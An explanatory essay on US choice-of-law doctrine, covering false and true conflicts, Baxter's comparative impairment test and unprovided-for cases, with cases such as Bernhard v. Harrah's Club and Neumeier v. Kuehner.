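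Judge Jasen dissented, partly because the case involved two rules and the majority had classified only New Jersey's. The New York court had abolished immunity in *Bing v. Thunig* (1957) because liability ensures payment and warns people to be careful. New York's rule therefore regulated conduct as well as ensuring payment, and the alleged abuse had occurred partly in New York. Jasen also doubted that New Jersey still had a charity to protect, since the Boy Scouts had moved to Texas in 1979 and the Franciscan order had always been domiciled in Ohio. On his account, the conflict was close to false, but New York was the interested state.

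Simons replied in a footnote that New York's rule of liability was also loss-allocating. He described New Jersey's purpose broadly enough to cover charitable work in the state by an out-of-state organisation such as the Franciscans. *The Boy Scouts and Conflict of Laws Doctrines*, a law teacher's 2012 piece in JURIST, called the case "infamous" and urged courts to abandon the doctrines behind it.

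Jasen's argument about classification seems stronger. Making a careless organisation pay both compensates the victim and gives other organisations a reason to take care, so a judge can't tell from these effects which one is the rule's purpose. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), which Richman diagrams as a false conflict, a Mexican family sued a Californian over a fatal accident in California. Mexico limited damages to $1,946.73 to protect defendants from ruin, but there was no Mexican defendant to protect. California had no limit, and its judges took the purpose of full liability to be deterring negligence in the state. They therefore treated it as a rule that regulates conduct, while Simons treated New York's rule of full liability as one that allocates a loss.

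The majority in *Schultz* also departed from Currie. If New York had any interest in deterring negligence by charities at its camps, this was a true conflict, and Currie's fifth step would have required a New York court to apply New York law. Simons avoided that result by asking which state's interest was greater, a comparison Currie wanted to leave to legislatures.

### Why this part of the method won acceptance

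Proctor wrote that *Babcock* won "widespread acclaim from legal scholars", including Cavers and Currie. The main attraction of a false conflict is that a judge can resolve it without deciding which state's policy is better or more important. The state whose law isn't applied has no interest at stake in the case, so even its own judges should be able to accept the result. If courts in both states agree on the purposes of the laws, they will choose the same law, and the plaintiff gains nothing by forum shopping. Currie's instruction to apply forum law in a true conflict has none of these advantages.

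The idea has also spread to courts that never adopted the rest of Currie's method. George found that only California, New Jersey and the District of Columbia used the pure method as their general rule for injury cases in 2004. Many more states followed the Second Restatement, the American Law Institute's 1971 replacement for the First, under which judges weigh several factors to find the state with the most significant relationship to the case. If a state has no interest, its law is less likely to apply, but judges still weigh the other factors. Texas has officially followed the Second Restatement in injury cases since 1979, but George found that its courts used Currie's test, or some aspect of it, in 21.01 per cent of the civil cases that invoked the Restatement's test. He counts these as errors. They suggest that judges find Currie's method hard to resist, though they don't prove that it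 is right.

The conflicts scholar Kermit Roosevelt has attacked the category of false conflicts itself. The American Law Institute's current draft of a Third Restatement would make such conflicts rarer. Vázquez and Bogue report that the draft keeps Currie's idea that choice of law is partly a matter of interpretation, but contains no instruction to infer a law's reach from its purpose. If nobody with authority has settled how far a state's law reaches, courts may presume that it covers everyone and everything within the state's borders, as well as the state's residents elsewhere. In *Babcock*, that presumption would bring the accident within both Ontario's and New York's law, because it happened in Ontario and everyone in the car came from New York. The court would then need a further rule to decide which law has priority.

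## True conflicts and the comparative impairment test

Currie's method needs a rule of priority too, because sometimes both states have an interest. In a true conflict, the two states' rules differ, and applying either would serve its purpose. Applying one state's rule sets back the other state's purpose, so knowing what the laws are for doesn't settle the case. Mrs Pratt's guaranty was a true conflict if Maine adopted its rule to benefit Maine creditors.

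The first true conflict that the Supreme Court of California recognised after adopting interest analysis arose from a suit against Harrah's, a Nevada casino (Passler, *Comparative Impairment*, 1991). On 24 July 1971, Fern and Philip Myers drove there from California and drank until they were obviously unfit to drive. Early the next morning, on a California highway, Mrs Myers let the car drift across the centre line into a motorcycle. The rider, Richard Bernhard, also a Californian, was severely injured and sued the casino in California for continuing to serve the couple. California's courts held tavern owners liable to people whom an obviously drunk customer later injured, but Nevada did not.

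California's rule protected residents injured by drunk drivers in the state, including Bernhard, while Nevada's rule protected its tavern owners, including Harrah's, from ruinous claims over the drinks they served.

### Currie's two answers

If both states seem to have an interest, Currie wanted the judge to look again at the forum's own policy before declaring a true conflict, as Traynor did in *Bernkrant*. The judge should ask whether a "moderate and restrained interpretation" of that policy would still extend it to the case. Herma Hill Kay, a law professor at Berkeley, calls the situation before this second look an apparent true conflict.

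In Bernhard's case, California made tavern owners liable partly to protect people on its roads, and a drunk driver is just as dangerous to them if she drank in Nevada. A restrained reading of the rule therefore probably doesn't remove the conflict. It would if the rule were meant only to discipline California taverns, because the rule would then serve no purpose in Nevada. A judge who narrowed the rule only because Nevada had a strong claim would be comparing the two states' policies while claiming to interpret one of them.

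If both states still have an interest after the second look, Currie would have the court apply forum law, though not because it is the better law. He called choosing between two states' legitimate interests "a political function of a very high order", which a democracy should not give to its courts. A legislature can hold hearings, strike bargains and answer to voters, while a judge has the arguments of two private parties. Currie thought Congress could make the choice, since the Constitution lets it prescribe the effect of one state's laws in another. Until Congress did so, he saw no good reason for judges to set aside a policy that their own lawmakers had adopted and that was at stake in the case.

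*Theory Wars in the Conflict of Laws* (Weinberg, 2005) follows the United States Supreme Court's decisions to show that the Constitution permits this answer. In *Home Insurance Co. v. Dick* (1930), the Court held that a state with no relevant connection to a case cannot govern it. In *Alaska Packers* (1935), litigants relied on the Constitution's requirement that each state give "full faith and credit" to the others' acts. Justice Stone replied that a literal reading would be absurd, because each state's statute would then apply in the other state's courts but never in its own. Under *Allstate Insurance Co. v. Hague* (1981), a state may apply its law if its contacts with the case give it interests that make the choice neither arbitrary nor fundamentally unfair. In a true conflict, both states can usually meet that standard.

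Under Currie's rule, then, Bernhard wins in California and would presumably lose in Nevada, so the rule invites forum shopping.

### How often courts choose their own law

Currie's steps should lead courts to forum law more often than the place-of-event rule does. Of the fourteen variations on Mrs Pratt's case that have connections to both states, the place-of-event rule leads to forum law in six and Currie's steps in ten. Those ten are all eight cases in which both states or neither has an interest, and two of the six in which only one does. Real lawsuits don't arrive in such even proportions, so the figures indicate only the direction of the difference.

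*The Real Risk of Forum Shopping* reports that Patrick Borchers, in a 1992 statistical study of decided cases, found courts much more likely to apply forum law under each of the modern theories than under the First Restatement. Currie's fifth step can't fully explain this, since the Second Restatement and most other modern approaches contain no such instruction. Open-ended tests may leave judges freer to choose the law they know.

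Borchers later acknowledged how little such studies, including his own, measure. They code yes-or-no facts, such as whether the court applied forum law, so *Babcock*, where New York was the only interested state, is coded the same way as a decision in which a judge disregarded another state's strong claim. Plaintiffs also choose where to sue, and under modern methods their lawyers have more reason to pick a state that will apply a favourable law of its own. The studies therefore show that courts apply forum law more often under modern methods, but not how many of those decisions were wrong.

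The preference for forum law predates Currie. According to Tsang's *An Empirical Study on Choice of Law in China*, Nussbaum coined the phrase "homeward trend" for it in 1932, and commentators have long attributed the same tendency to Chinese courts.

### Baxter's test

William Baxter proposed a different answer in *Choice of Law and the Federal System* (1963). He accepted Currie's treatment of false conflicts but thought Currie had stopped too early. Currie asked whether applying a rule to a case would serve its purpose and expected a yes or a no. Baxter pointed out that the answer is often "to some extent", so a judge can compare how much each rule's purpose is at stake.

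Baxter distinguished two kinds of governmental objective, as Passler explains. A state's internal objective is the balance it has struck at home between competing private interests, such as those of tavern owners and road users. Its external objective is to have courts elsewhere respect that balance in cases that cross its borders. In a true conflict, one state's external objective has to give way. Under Baxter's principle, the court should subordinate the external objective of the state whose internal objective will suffer less "in cases like the one at hand". Later writers call this principle comparative impairment.

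The test measures how much a policy would be set back, not how good it is, so a judge may think Nevada's protection of tavern owners foolish and still have to apply it. If a Reno bar serves a Reno customer who then runs over a Reno pedestrian, the case is central to Nevada's policy, and imposing liability would leave little of that policy. Harrah's customers were Californians driving home to California, a case less central to the policy. The comparison concerns a class of cases, so the sums at stake between two particular litigants don't matter.

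Baxter did not trust state judges to apply the test, because they help to make the local policies they would be comparing. *General Thoughts on Choice-of-Law in a Federal System*, a working paper from New York University's Jean Monnet Center, quotes his analogy with baseball, which would soon lose popularity if the first player to rule on a disputed play replaced the umpire. Baxter wanted federal courts to act as umpires by working out rules more specific than the bare principle and checking that state courts followed them. His plan required the Supreme Court to overrule *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941), which it has never done. Under *Klaxon*, a federal court follows the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits.

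An invented example shows why states might accept such a system. Neighbouring states X and Y have two types of true conflict. In type-1 cases, which are close to the centre of X's policy, X loses 8 if the court displaces its law, and Y loses 2 if the court displaces Y's. In type-2 cases, the figures are reversed. Each state's courts hear one case of each type.

| Case | Under forum law | Under comparative impairment |
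|---|---|---|
| Type 1, in X's court | X's law applies, Y loses 2 | X's law applies, Y loses 2 |
| Type 1, in Y's court | Y's law applies, X loses 8 | X's law applies, Y loses 2 |
| Type 2, in X's court | X's law applies, Y loses 8 | Y's law applies, X loses 2 |
| Type 2, in Y's court | Y's law applies, X loses 2 | Y's law applies, X loses 2 |
| Total | X loses 10, Y loses 10 | X loses 4, Y loses 4 |

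The two columns differ only in the two middle cases. X's judges give way in the type-2 case before them, so X loses 2. In return, Y's judges give way in a type-1 case, which spares X a loss of 8. Y likewise loses 2 in the type-1 case and avoids a loss of 8 in the type-2 case.

X's gain depends on this exchange, so it can disappear if the stakes are lopsided. Suppose type-2 cases matter five times as much, so that in each one Y loses 40 if the court displaces its law and X loses 10. Under forum law, X then loses 18 and Y loses 42. Under comparative impairment, X loses 20 and Y loses only 4. The combined loss falls from 60 to 24, but X is worse off than under forum law because its judges now give up 10 to save 8. X breaks even when type-2 cases matter four times as much as they did originally, and beyond that it has no selfish reason to take part. The same happens if type-2 cases keep their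 original weight but become more than four times as common. X's gain also depends on where people sue. If all four of the original cases come before X's courts, X loses nothing under forum law and 4 under comparative impairment.

Choice-of-law rules that look neutral can favor one state when the states' stakes are unequal. In an example in *General Thoughts on Choice-of-Law in a Federal System*, Germany's main contacts with Spain are German tourists going there and Spanish workers coming to Germany. One rule applies a consumer's home law to consumer contracts, and another applies a couple's home law to divorce. Both sound neutral, but together they select German law every time. The working paper concludes that a union of states should write the rules itself instead of only checking that each state's rules are neutral in form.

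### The California cases

In 1976 the California Supreme Court adopted Baxter's test, though without the umpires he had proposed. In *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club*, it unanimously rejected the automatic use of forum law in true conflicts. It would instead apply the law of the state whose interest would suffer more if its law were not applied, without deciding which state had the worthier policy. The casino had advertised for Californian customers and kept serving them after they were drunk, knowing that they would probably drive home. The court reasoned that exempting the casino would significantly weaken California's protection of its roads, and that liability would harm Nevada's policy less because only taverns that actively sought Californian customers would face it, and they could insure against it. The court applied California law.

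The court also argued, unconvincingly, that civil liability would be no great further burden because Nevada already made it a crime to go on serving a drunken customer. A legislature may choose a fixed penalty precisely because it wants to spare taverns open-ended damages. The court spoke of California's "important and abiding interest", but in 1978 the California legislature abolished this kind of tavern liability and named *Bernhard* among the decisions it was overriding.

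California's appeal courts soon reached opposite results in two cases. In *Hall v. University of Nevada* (1977), a university employee on official business caused a crash in California. Nevada law capped the state's liability at $25,000 per claimant, and the plaintiffs had won $1.5 million. The judges applied California law because Nevada had chosen to do business on California's roads. (Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, private parties have needed a state's consent to sue it in another state's courts.) In *Cable v. Sahara Tahoe Corp.* (1979), a California passenger was injured in a one-car accident in Nevada and sued the tavern, as Bernhard had. The court decided that liability would damage Nevada's policy more than denying it would damage California's, and the passenger lost. *Bernhard* and *Cable* closely match the two types of case in the invented example.

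In *Offshore Rental Co. v. Continental Oil Co.* (1978), the California Supreme Court applied Louisiana law. Offshore, a California company that leased drilling equipment, sent its vice-president, Howard Kaylor, to Louisiana to meet Continental's representatives. Continental's employees negligently injured him on its premises. Continental compensated Kaylor, but Offshore sued for $5 million for the loss of a "key" employee. Louisiana did not allow such claims, to protect people who act negligently there from excessive liability. The court assumed that California did allow them, to protect California employers from economic loss.

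To compare the impairments, Justice Tobriner asked whether each law had lost support over time, whether it was archaic and isolated among the states, and whether anyone still enforced it. He found the California statute "unusual and outmoded" and Louisiana's rule "prevalent and progressive". He also noted that the accident had happened in Louisiana, and applied Louisiana law. In 1985 the same court examined the California statute properly and decided that it gave employers no such claim. The two states' laws were therefore the same, and the court had found a true conflict only because it had assumed that the statute allowed the claim.

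In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), employees at a brokerage's office in Atlanta, Georgia, recorded phone calls with clients in California without telling them. California law requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to the recording, while Georgia law requires only one person's consent. The court found a true conflict, in which applying Georgia law would impair California's interest more than applying California law would impair Georgia's. If Georgia law governed, firms could record Californians freely from offices outside the state, which would seriously weaken California's protection. If California law governed, a Georgia firm would only have to tell its Californian callers that it was recording, and could treat all its other calls as before.

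That reasoning applied to future calls. For past calls, the brokerage might reasonably have relied on Georgia law, and awarding damages would have harmed Georgia's interest in letting people who act there rely on its law. Refusing damages would do little harm to California's interest, since protecting privacy in later calls did not require them. The court therefore let the clients seek an injunction against further secret recording but not damages for past recording. Neither Currie's forum-law rule nor applying one state's law to the whole case would have produced this division.

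In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), Terry McCann had inhaled asbestos in 1957 while workers installed a Foster Wheeler boiler at an Oklahoma refinery. He later moved to California, where doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos, in 2005. Oklahoma barred claims over improvements to land ten years after the builders finished, whether or not anyone had yet fallen ill. California gave asbestos victims time to sue after the disease had disabled them. The appeal court thought that Oklahoma's rule concerned only Oklahoma companies, and Foster Wheeler was based in New York. The California Supreme Court disagreed, because a state may want to offer the same protection to any business that works there. It held that Oklahoma's interest would suffer more if its law were not applied, because a company's liability for work in Oklahoma would then depend on where the injured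 person later chose to live.

In these four decisions of the state's highest court, forum law governed once, another state's law governed twice, and *Kearney* applied some of each. The sample is tiny, but the test has clearly not been a disguised preference for forum law. The results follow territory quite closely. Bernhard's collision and the *Hall* crash happened in California, Kaylor's accident in Louisiana, the *Cable* crash in Nevada and McCann's exposure in Oklahoma. In each case, the court applied the law of that place, as Beale would have done.

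Louisiana put a similar idea into its code in 1991, in an article that selects the law of the state whose policies would suffer most if its law were not applied. According to the official comments, the article resembles Baxter's test only in its "most basic premise". Passler compares the article's stated aims with Baxter's and thinks they have much more in common.

### Measuring impairment without ranking policies

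Leo Kanowitz, a California law professor, did not believe that judges could compare impairments without comparing merits. According to Passler, he argued that a judge who asks which interest a state holds more intensely is doing almost the same thing as one who asks which law is better. Kanowitz cited an appeal court that discussed comparative impairment under a subheading in which it told the lower court to "weigh" facts and policies. A Missouri appeal court was no clearer in 1986, when it announced that it was adopting interest analysis for true conflicts and, five paragraphs later, that it was adopting comparative impairment.

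*Offshore Rental* is the best evidence for Kanowitz's argument, because a court that prefers a "progressive" law to an "outmoded" one is judging the quality of the laws. Kay noticed that Tobriner supported his remark about archaic laws with a passage that Baxter had cited as an example of the value judgment his test would avoid. *Courts and the Second Conflicts Restatement* (Borchers 1997) lists the decision among those showing that courts strongly prefer the better rule, especially in injury cases.

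The charge is less convincing against *Kearney*, where the judges could ask how many calls each choice would affect and what a firm would have to do to comply. A judge who thought Georgia's recording law more sensible than California's could still have reached the same result, whereas a judge who admired California's statute probably would not have agreed with the court in *Offshore Rental*.

O'Connor and Allen (1999), in *Second Generation of Law and Economics of Conflict of Laws*, acknowledge that Baxter's comparative impairment test appeals to anyone interested in economics because it aims to reduce the total loss. But they argue that judges lack the data and the grasp of complex legal problems to apply it as scrupulously as he wanted. They also draw on public choice theory, which studies how officials and interest groups pursue their own advantage. They would keep the basic concepts of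 the First Restatement and change the rules that have worked badly, hoping to make decisions more predictable and less biased.

Baxter's supporters can accept much of this. He wanted specific rules himself, and comparative impairment may work better as a guide for writing rules than as a test for judges deciding individual cases. *General Thoughts on Choice-of-Law in a Federal System* observes that attempts to turn the test into precise rules have produced rules strikingly like the European ones, which look for the place with the closest relationship to the dispute. The draft Third Restatement also relies on rules for particular subjects, and Vázquez and Bogue find that these leave little room for analysing states' interests. If Baxter's test mostly leads to the place of the accident, a rule that names that place is easier to apply.

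The bargain between states also requires less measurement than the test does. In the invented example, suppose Y's losses were 200 in type-1 cases and 800 in type-2 cases, while X's remained 8 and 2. A judge comparing the raw figures would apply Y's law every time. But X would still gain by giving way in type-2 cases in return for type-1 cases, and so would Y. Each state needs to know only which of its own cases matter more to it, and its legislators and judges can decide that without ranking the other state's policy. A judge who has a single case and no agreed rule still faces the difficulty of comparing the two states' losses.

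Kay objected instead that *Bernhard* had confused Currie's second look at the forum's policy with Baxter's comparison, and she thought that *Offshore Rental* had left out the second look altogether. From 1961, when *Bernkrant* introduced a kind of interest analysis, until *Bernhard* in 1976, no California court identified a true conflict. In the next three years the courts identified three more. She believed that judges now liked the test so much that they found reasons to use it. The imaginary California claim in *Offshore Rental* supports her view. A court can avoid this fault by finishing the interpretation of its own law before it compares anything. This supports keeping Currie's second look, but not necessarily his forum-law rule. Kay, however, wanted California to return to forum law, partly because she saw no sign that comparative impairment had made results more uniform.

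### Whether other states will reciprocate

The umpires Baxter proposed were never established, so each state's judges must decide for themselves whether to defer to the other state. In the invented example, if X's judges follow comparative impairment while Y's judges keep applying their own law, X loses 12 and Y loses 2. Each state loses 4 if both follow comparative impairment and 10 if neither does. Whatever Y does, X loses less by applying its own law, and the same is true for Y.

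Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. In the version in Weinberg's *Against Comity* (1991), a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each gets six months. If only one confesses, that one gets three months and the other gets five years. If both confess, each gets two years. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both serve two years when they could have served six months. The conflicts scholars Larry Kramer and Lea Brilmayer argued that courts can escape the dilemma because they face the same problem repeatedly. Over time, they can learn that mutual deference, or comity, benefits them.

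Weinberg calls Kramer's argument speculative. Kramer concedes that a state gains little by giving way on its own, so the argument depends on reciprocity, which Weinberg doubts courts can practise. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma both players move in every round, but a court with a case before it chooses for both states, and the same question may never come before the other state's courts. An AI assistant that serves both communities would at least see the cases on both sides. Weinberg adds that courts have already tried neutral rules, under the First Restatement, and first evaded them and then revolted against them. Judges also have a duty to enforce their own state's law when it applies, and in a true conflict it does apply. On her view, the interested forum should apply its own law even when that law favours the defendant.

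The comparison with the First Restatement is weaker evidence than she suggests. By her own account, its rules failed partly because they gave irrational results in false conflicts, but Kramer and Brilmayer would use neutral rules only for true conflicts. Her point about repeated play is harder to answer. *General Thoughts on Choice-of-Law in a Federal System*, which is sympathetic to cooperation, accepts that states can police one another only if they can see when a court has broken the rules. That is possible with clear rules but not with a broad standard such as "the greater impairment", because a court can nearly always describe its own state's loss as the greater. California's courts deferred to Louisiana in *Offshore Rental* and to Oklahoma in *McCann* without asking whether either state would do the same for California. Those decisions show that judges will sometimes defer to another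 state, but not that other states reciprocate.

Baxter saw a related weakness in his test. He wanted the court to consult the whole law of the state the test selected, including its choice-of-law rules. If that state followed a different method, its rules might point back to the other state, and the policy the test was meant to protect would suffer. Baxter could only recommend that every state adopt comparative impairment. Congress could require it, but as Weinberg notes in her 2005 article, Congress has used its power over full faith and credit almost entirely to make states honour one another's judgments, and has left them free to prefer their own laws.

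## Cases that no rule's purpose reaches

The comparative impairment test assumes that each state loses something when a court sets its law aside. In a variation on Mrs Pratt's guaranty where a Maine wife makes the promise to a Massachusetts creditor, neither state loses anything. Currie called this an unprovided-for case, one in which the two states' rules differ but neither state has an interest in applying its own.

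An unprovided-for case arises when the claimant comes from the state whose rule favours the defendant, and the defendant comes from the state whose rule favours the claimant. Each party would do better under the other's home law. In a true conflict, each party relies on his own state's law because it favours him. In Richman's diagrams, an unprovided-for case is the one in which both arrows cross into the other state's column.

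Currie encountered the problem early, in a 1958 article about claims that survive the wrongdoer's death, which California allowed and Arizona did not. If an Arizonan sues the estate of a dead Californian, Arizona has no estate to protect and California has no victim to compensate. Currie thought such cases comparatively rare, but critics emphasized them. Richman cites Twerski, a law professor who saw them as an embarrassment to the whole method. Currie had promised that a rule's purpose would show judges when to apply it, but in these cases neither rule's purpose gives judges a reason to apply it.

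### Two similar claims with opposite results

In *Erwin v. Thomas* (Oregon Supreme Court, 1973), Ruby Erwin sued for loss of consortium, the loss of a spouse's company and help. She alleged that a truck driver named Thomas had negligently injured her husband in Washington, where the couple lived. Thomas lived in Oregon and was driving for an Oregon company. Washington's judges had refused wives this claim, but an Oregon statute allowed it.

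Justice Holman thought Washington's rule protected defendants, and no Washington defendant would have to pay. Oregon's rule protected married women, but he found it far-fetched that the Oregon legislature had in mind every wife in the nation whose husband might be injured outside Oregon. Since neither state had a vital interest, he thought an Oregon court could do "what comes naturally" and apply Oregon law, which allowed Mrs Erwin's claim to proceed. He relied on Currie's remark that forum law is the more convenient choice.

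Six years earlier, in *Casey v. Manson Construction Co.* (1967), the same court had decided the reverse case. An Oregon wife sued over an injury that a Washington resident had negligently caused to her husband in Washington. This was a true conflict, and the court applied Washington law because it thought Washington residents should not have to adjust to the home law of every traveller they might injure. The Oregon wife therefore lost, while Mrs Erwin, from Washington, could sue under a statute that Oregon had passed for wives like the one in *Casey*. Each decision makes sense in terms of interests, but the difference in outcome would be hard to justify to the Oregon wife.

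Justice Bryson dissented. He read the statute as giving Oregon wives the same civil rights as Oregon husbands, and he did not see how Oregon's legislature could do the same for Washington wives. Holman had said nearly the same about the legislature's intent, but the two disagreed about what a court should do once it accepts that view.

In *Neumeier v. Kuehner* (1972), the parties' homes followed the same pattern, but the New York Court of Appeals reached the opposite result. On 7 May 1969 Arthur Kuehner drove from Buffalo, New York, to Fort Erie, Ontario, and picked up Amie Neumeier, who lived there. A train hit the car at a railway crossing in Ontario and killed both men. Neumeier's widow sued Kuehner's estate and the railway company in New York. Ontario had by then softened the guest statute at issue in *Babcock*, so that a passenger could recover for gross negligence. New York law required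 only ordinary negligence. If the statute protected drivers from ungrateful passengers, as the judges now thought likely, it was presumably meant for Ontario drivers, and Kuehner was a New Yorker. New York's rule was meant to compensate New York victims, and Neumeier lived in Ontario.

Chief Judge Fuld, who had written *Babcock*, held that the defendants could rely on Ontario's statute. He admitted that the decisions since *Babcock* had been inconsistent, partly because judges often find it hard to discover a rule's purpose, and laid down narrower rules for passengers' claims. If host and guest live in the same state and the car is registered there, that state's law governs. If they live in different states, a driver who caused the accident in his own state keeps any protection its law gives him, and a guest injured in his own state normally keeps any right to recover under its law. In the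 remaining cases the law of the place of the accident normally governs, but a court may depart from it if doing so would advance the purposes of the laws without upsetting the multistate system.

Mrs Neumeier's claim was one that no rule's purpose reached. Her lawyers could point out that New York required insurance that covered its drivers wherever they crashed, but Fuld replied that the requirement exists to cover liability, not to create it. He thought an exception would serve no New York purpose, and he worried about forum shopping. That worry seems misplaced here, since a driver's home state is an obvious place to sue his estate.

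Judge Bergan objected in dissent that a New York guest could recover from a New York host after a crash in Ontario, while an Ontario guest in the same circumstances could not. He thought it improper for people's rights to depend on where they live. Judge Breitel agreed with the result but wanted a narrower ground. He wrote that states are concerned with events in their territory and with visitors there, as well as with their own residents. If that is true of Ontario's guest statute, Ontario did have an interest in Mrs Neumeier's case, and the conflict was false.

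### Why *Hurtado* fits two descriptions

The parties' homes form the same pattern in *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), a Supreme Court of California case in which Mexican law would have capped the damages. Antonio Hurtado, visiting from the Mexican state of Zacatecas, died in Sacramento County when his cousin Manuel's car hit a parked pickup truck. His widow and children sued Manuel and the truck's owner, both Californians. Justice Sullivan, writing for a unanimous court, held that Mexico had no interest in applying its cap because it had no defendant to protect, and that a California court applies California law when the foreign state has no interest in having its own law applied.

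Sullivan also discussed California's own interest, although the holding did not depend on it. He separated three aspects of wrongful death law. Compensation concerns local survivors, deterrence concerns everybody within the state's borders, and a cap on damages concerns local defendants. California therefore had no interest in compensating a Mexican family, but it had an interest in deterring careless driving on its roads. A judge who counts only compensation will find that neither state has an interest, so the case is unprovided for. If the judge also counts deterrence, only California has an interest and the conflict is false, which is how Richman classifies it.

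The Hurtado family would have won in California whether their case was a false conflict or an unprovided-for case, since California was the forum. The classification would have mattered if they had sued in Mexico before judges who followed Currie. Those judges would have applied California law and awarded full damages in a false conflict, but applied their own law and its cap in an unprovided-for case.

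So the classification depends on how much weight one gives the deterrent purpose, and the evidence of deterrence is thin. Sullivan argued that unlimited liability deters more than limited liability. That may be true of manufacturers, but it is doubtful that a driver who already risks his own injury or death takes extra care because damages are uncapped.

A deterrent purpose would also have changed the analysis of *Erwin* if the accident had happened in Oregon, where Richman's diagram mistakenly puts it. Even with the accident in Washington, Oregon might want its trucking companies to choose and train their drivers carefully, whoever they hit. A judge who searches hard enough for purposes can turn many unprovided-for cases into false conflicts, which makes the unprovided-for category smaller but also less certain.

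### Forum law and shared policies

Currie favored forum law for reasons of justice as well as convenience. Kramer's *Interest Analysis and the Presumption of Forum Law* examines his argument through *Walton v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1956), the case Currie used to develop it. An Arkansas man sued a Delaware company in New York over an injury in Saudi Arabia. Neither side proved what Saudi law was, and the court dismissed the claim. Although New York had no interest in the accident, Currie would have let the man recover under New York law unless the company showed that Saudi Arabia had an interest. He argued that when no state's interest points to an answer, "justice between the parties" is the only consideration left, and judges can best find it in the accumulated experience of their own law.

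That argument is hard to reconcile with the results. As Kramer notes, Currie would have been equally content to see the man lose if he had sued in a state whose law barred such claims, and it is hard to see how both results could do justice between the same two parties. Under forum law, Mrs Erwin would also win in Oregon and lose in Washington. In a true conflict, a court that applies its own law at least serves a purpose of its own state, but here the choice of court benefits the claimant without advancing anyone's policy.

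Applying forum law would have answered Bergan's complaint by giving Mrs Neumeier the same claim as Miss Babcock. Currie raised a similar concern when he returned to the unprovided-for case and asked whether the Constitution, which limits discrimination against outsiders, requires a court to give a non-resident the benefit of forum law.

He also suggested that a court could look to other policies the two states share. This works fairly well in *Neumeier*. Both New York and Ontario make careless drivers pay for the injuries they cause, and Ontario's guest statute is an exception to that policy. If the reason for the exception is absent, the shared policy applies, and the widow need prove only ordinary negligence. Under the same reasoning, the Maine wife would be bound by her guaranty, since both states generally enforce contracts and the Massachusetts rule for wives was an exception.

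Appealing to a shared policy works less well in *Erwin*. Oregon and Washington both require a careless driver to compensate the person he injures, in this case Mr Erwin. But Washington had never accepted that his wife's separate loss called for payment, so the shared policy does not cover her claim. A broader policy of compensating everyone whom a careless driver harms would cover it, but Washington does not share that policy.

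### No law, no claim

Kramer denies that a court needs a default. In an ordinary lawsuit with no links to another state, judges presume that a complaint is good until the defendant challenges it. The plaintiff then has to point to some law that entitles him to recover. If the law requires negligence and a passenger sues a bus company without alleging that the driver was negligent, he loses, and nobody says that the judge must find another law to apply. Kramer would treat cases that touch several states in the same way. If no state has an interest in giving the plaintiff a right, he has no right, and the judge should dismiss the claim on the merits.

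On this view, Currie repeated the mistake he had found in the traditional rules. He treated choosing a law as a step that had to come before considering the parties' rights, so a case without an interested state seemed unresolved to him. In a separate article, *The Myth of the "Unprovided-For" Case* (1989), Kramer concluded that no case is unprovided for. Roosevelt (1999), in *The Myth of Choice of Law*, similarly holds that a plaintiff either has a right under some law or has not stated a claim.

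This reasoning is simple and rather persuasive when applied to *Erwin*. Washington gives Mrs Erwin no claim and Oregon's statute was not meant for her, so she loses, as Bryson thought she should. *Neumeier* is more awkward. The defendants raised the guest statute as a defence, and Kramer says that his analysis is the same for defences. The widow can rely on Ontario's general law of negligence, which surely covers an Ontario man who died on an Ontario road. Kuehner's estate then has to show that the guest statute covers a New York host. If the statute's purpose is to protect Ontario hosts, it does not, and the widow wins under Ontario's negligence law without the guest statute's exception.

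The table sets out what each approach would mean for the two claims.

| Approach | Mrs Erwin | Mrs Neumeier |
|---|---|---|
| Forum law | Can sue | Must prove ordinary negligence |
| Law of the place of the accident | Cannot sue | Must prove gross negligence |
| Policies the states share | Unclear | Probably must prove only ordinary negligence |
| No law, no claim | Cannot sue | Must prove only ordinary negligence, if the guest statute is a defence that does not cover Kuehner |

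Green (2017), in *The Return of the Unprovided-For Case*, thinks Kramer's argument has persuaded too many people. Advocates and critics of interest analysis both largely stopped discussing the problem after 1989. In Green's view, the gap in the law is real. Kramer showed that judges can always find some regulatory policy that supports an answer, but such a policy is only a reason for having a law. Judges who decide an unprovided-for case are therefore making law for it.

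Judges do that whenever existing law does not resolve a case, but Green argues that it is fatal to interest analysis. If policies that no state has turned into law can decide an unprovided-for case, they are relevant to every other choice-of-law case too. In *Babcock*, Fuld applied New York law because Ontario's statute had no purpose at stake. On Green's argument, he would also have had to weigh the general reasons for holding all the drivers on one road to one standard. Classifying a case as a true or false conflict would then no longer settle which law applies.

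A defender of Currie can reply that judges may turn to general policies only after finding that no existing rule covers the case. This reply is sound if something other than policy determines which cases a rule covers, but Currie determined a rule's reach by its policy. He would need to distinguish the policies that define existing rules from those that judges may use only to make new ones, and judges who have to guess at a legislature's aims can't easily do that. Green's objection is therefore much stronger against Currie than against a method that takes a rule's reach from its text or from a fixed presumption.

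### A gap or a permission

Kramer and Green disagree about whether there is a gap or a permission when neither rule's purpose is at stake. If there is a gap, somebody still has to decide the question, whereas a permission already answers it, because people may do whatever no rule forbids and owe nothing that no rule requires.

Neither answer fits every case, because the result depends on the general law that applies without the special rule. Washington's refusal of Mrs Erwin's claim reflected only the ordinary position that a person need not pay for a loss unless some law makes him, so without either state's special rule the defendants are not liable. Ontario's guest statute was an exception to a general duty of care towards passengers, so without the statute the duty applies again. Before treating a missing purpose as a permission, one therefore has to ask whether the rule that no longer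 applies imposed a duty or removed one.

Only a judge can dismiss a claim, because she comes to the case after the harm and can leave the loss where it fell. Someone who still has to act has no equivalent option, since doing nothing also affects other people. Suppose Kuehner had known, as he neared the railway crossing, that neither state's rule on guests had a purpose at stake in his case. He would have learned something about who might have to pay damages later, but nothing about whether to brake. Ontario's traffic laws and the ordinary duty not to risk his passenger's life still bound him. An AI assistant that meets an unprovided-for clash of norms is in Kuehner's position, not the judge's. Those two norms don't constrain what it does, but other obligations may still apply.

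General duties of care don't settle every question, though. They required Thomas to drive carefully near Mr Erwin, but they don't determine whether he also owed Mrs Erwin something for the loss of her husband's company. Where these duties also leave a question open, the person acting probably does have a free choice. He should be slow to reach that conclusion, since the New York judges attributed two different purposes to the same Ontario statute within nine years, and he may have overlooked a purpose that a rule does have.

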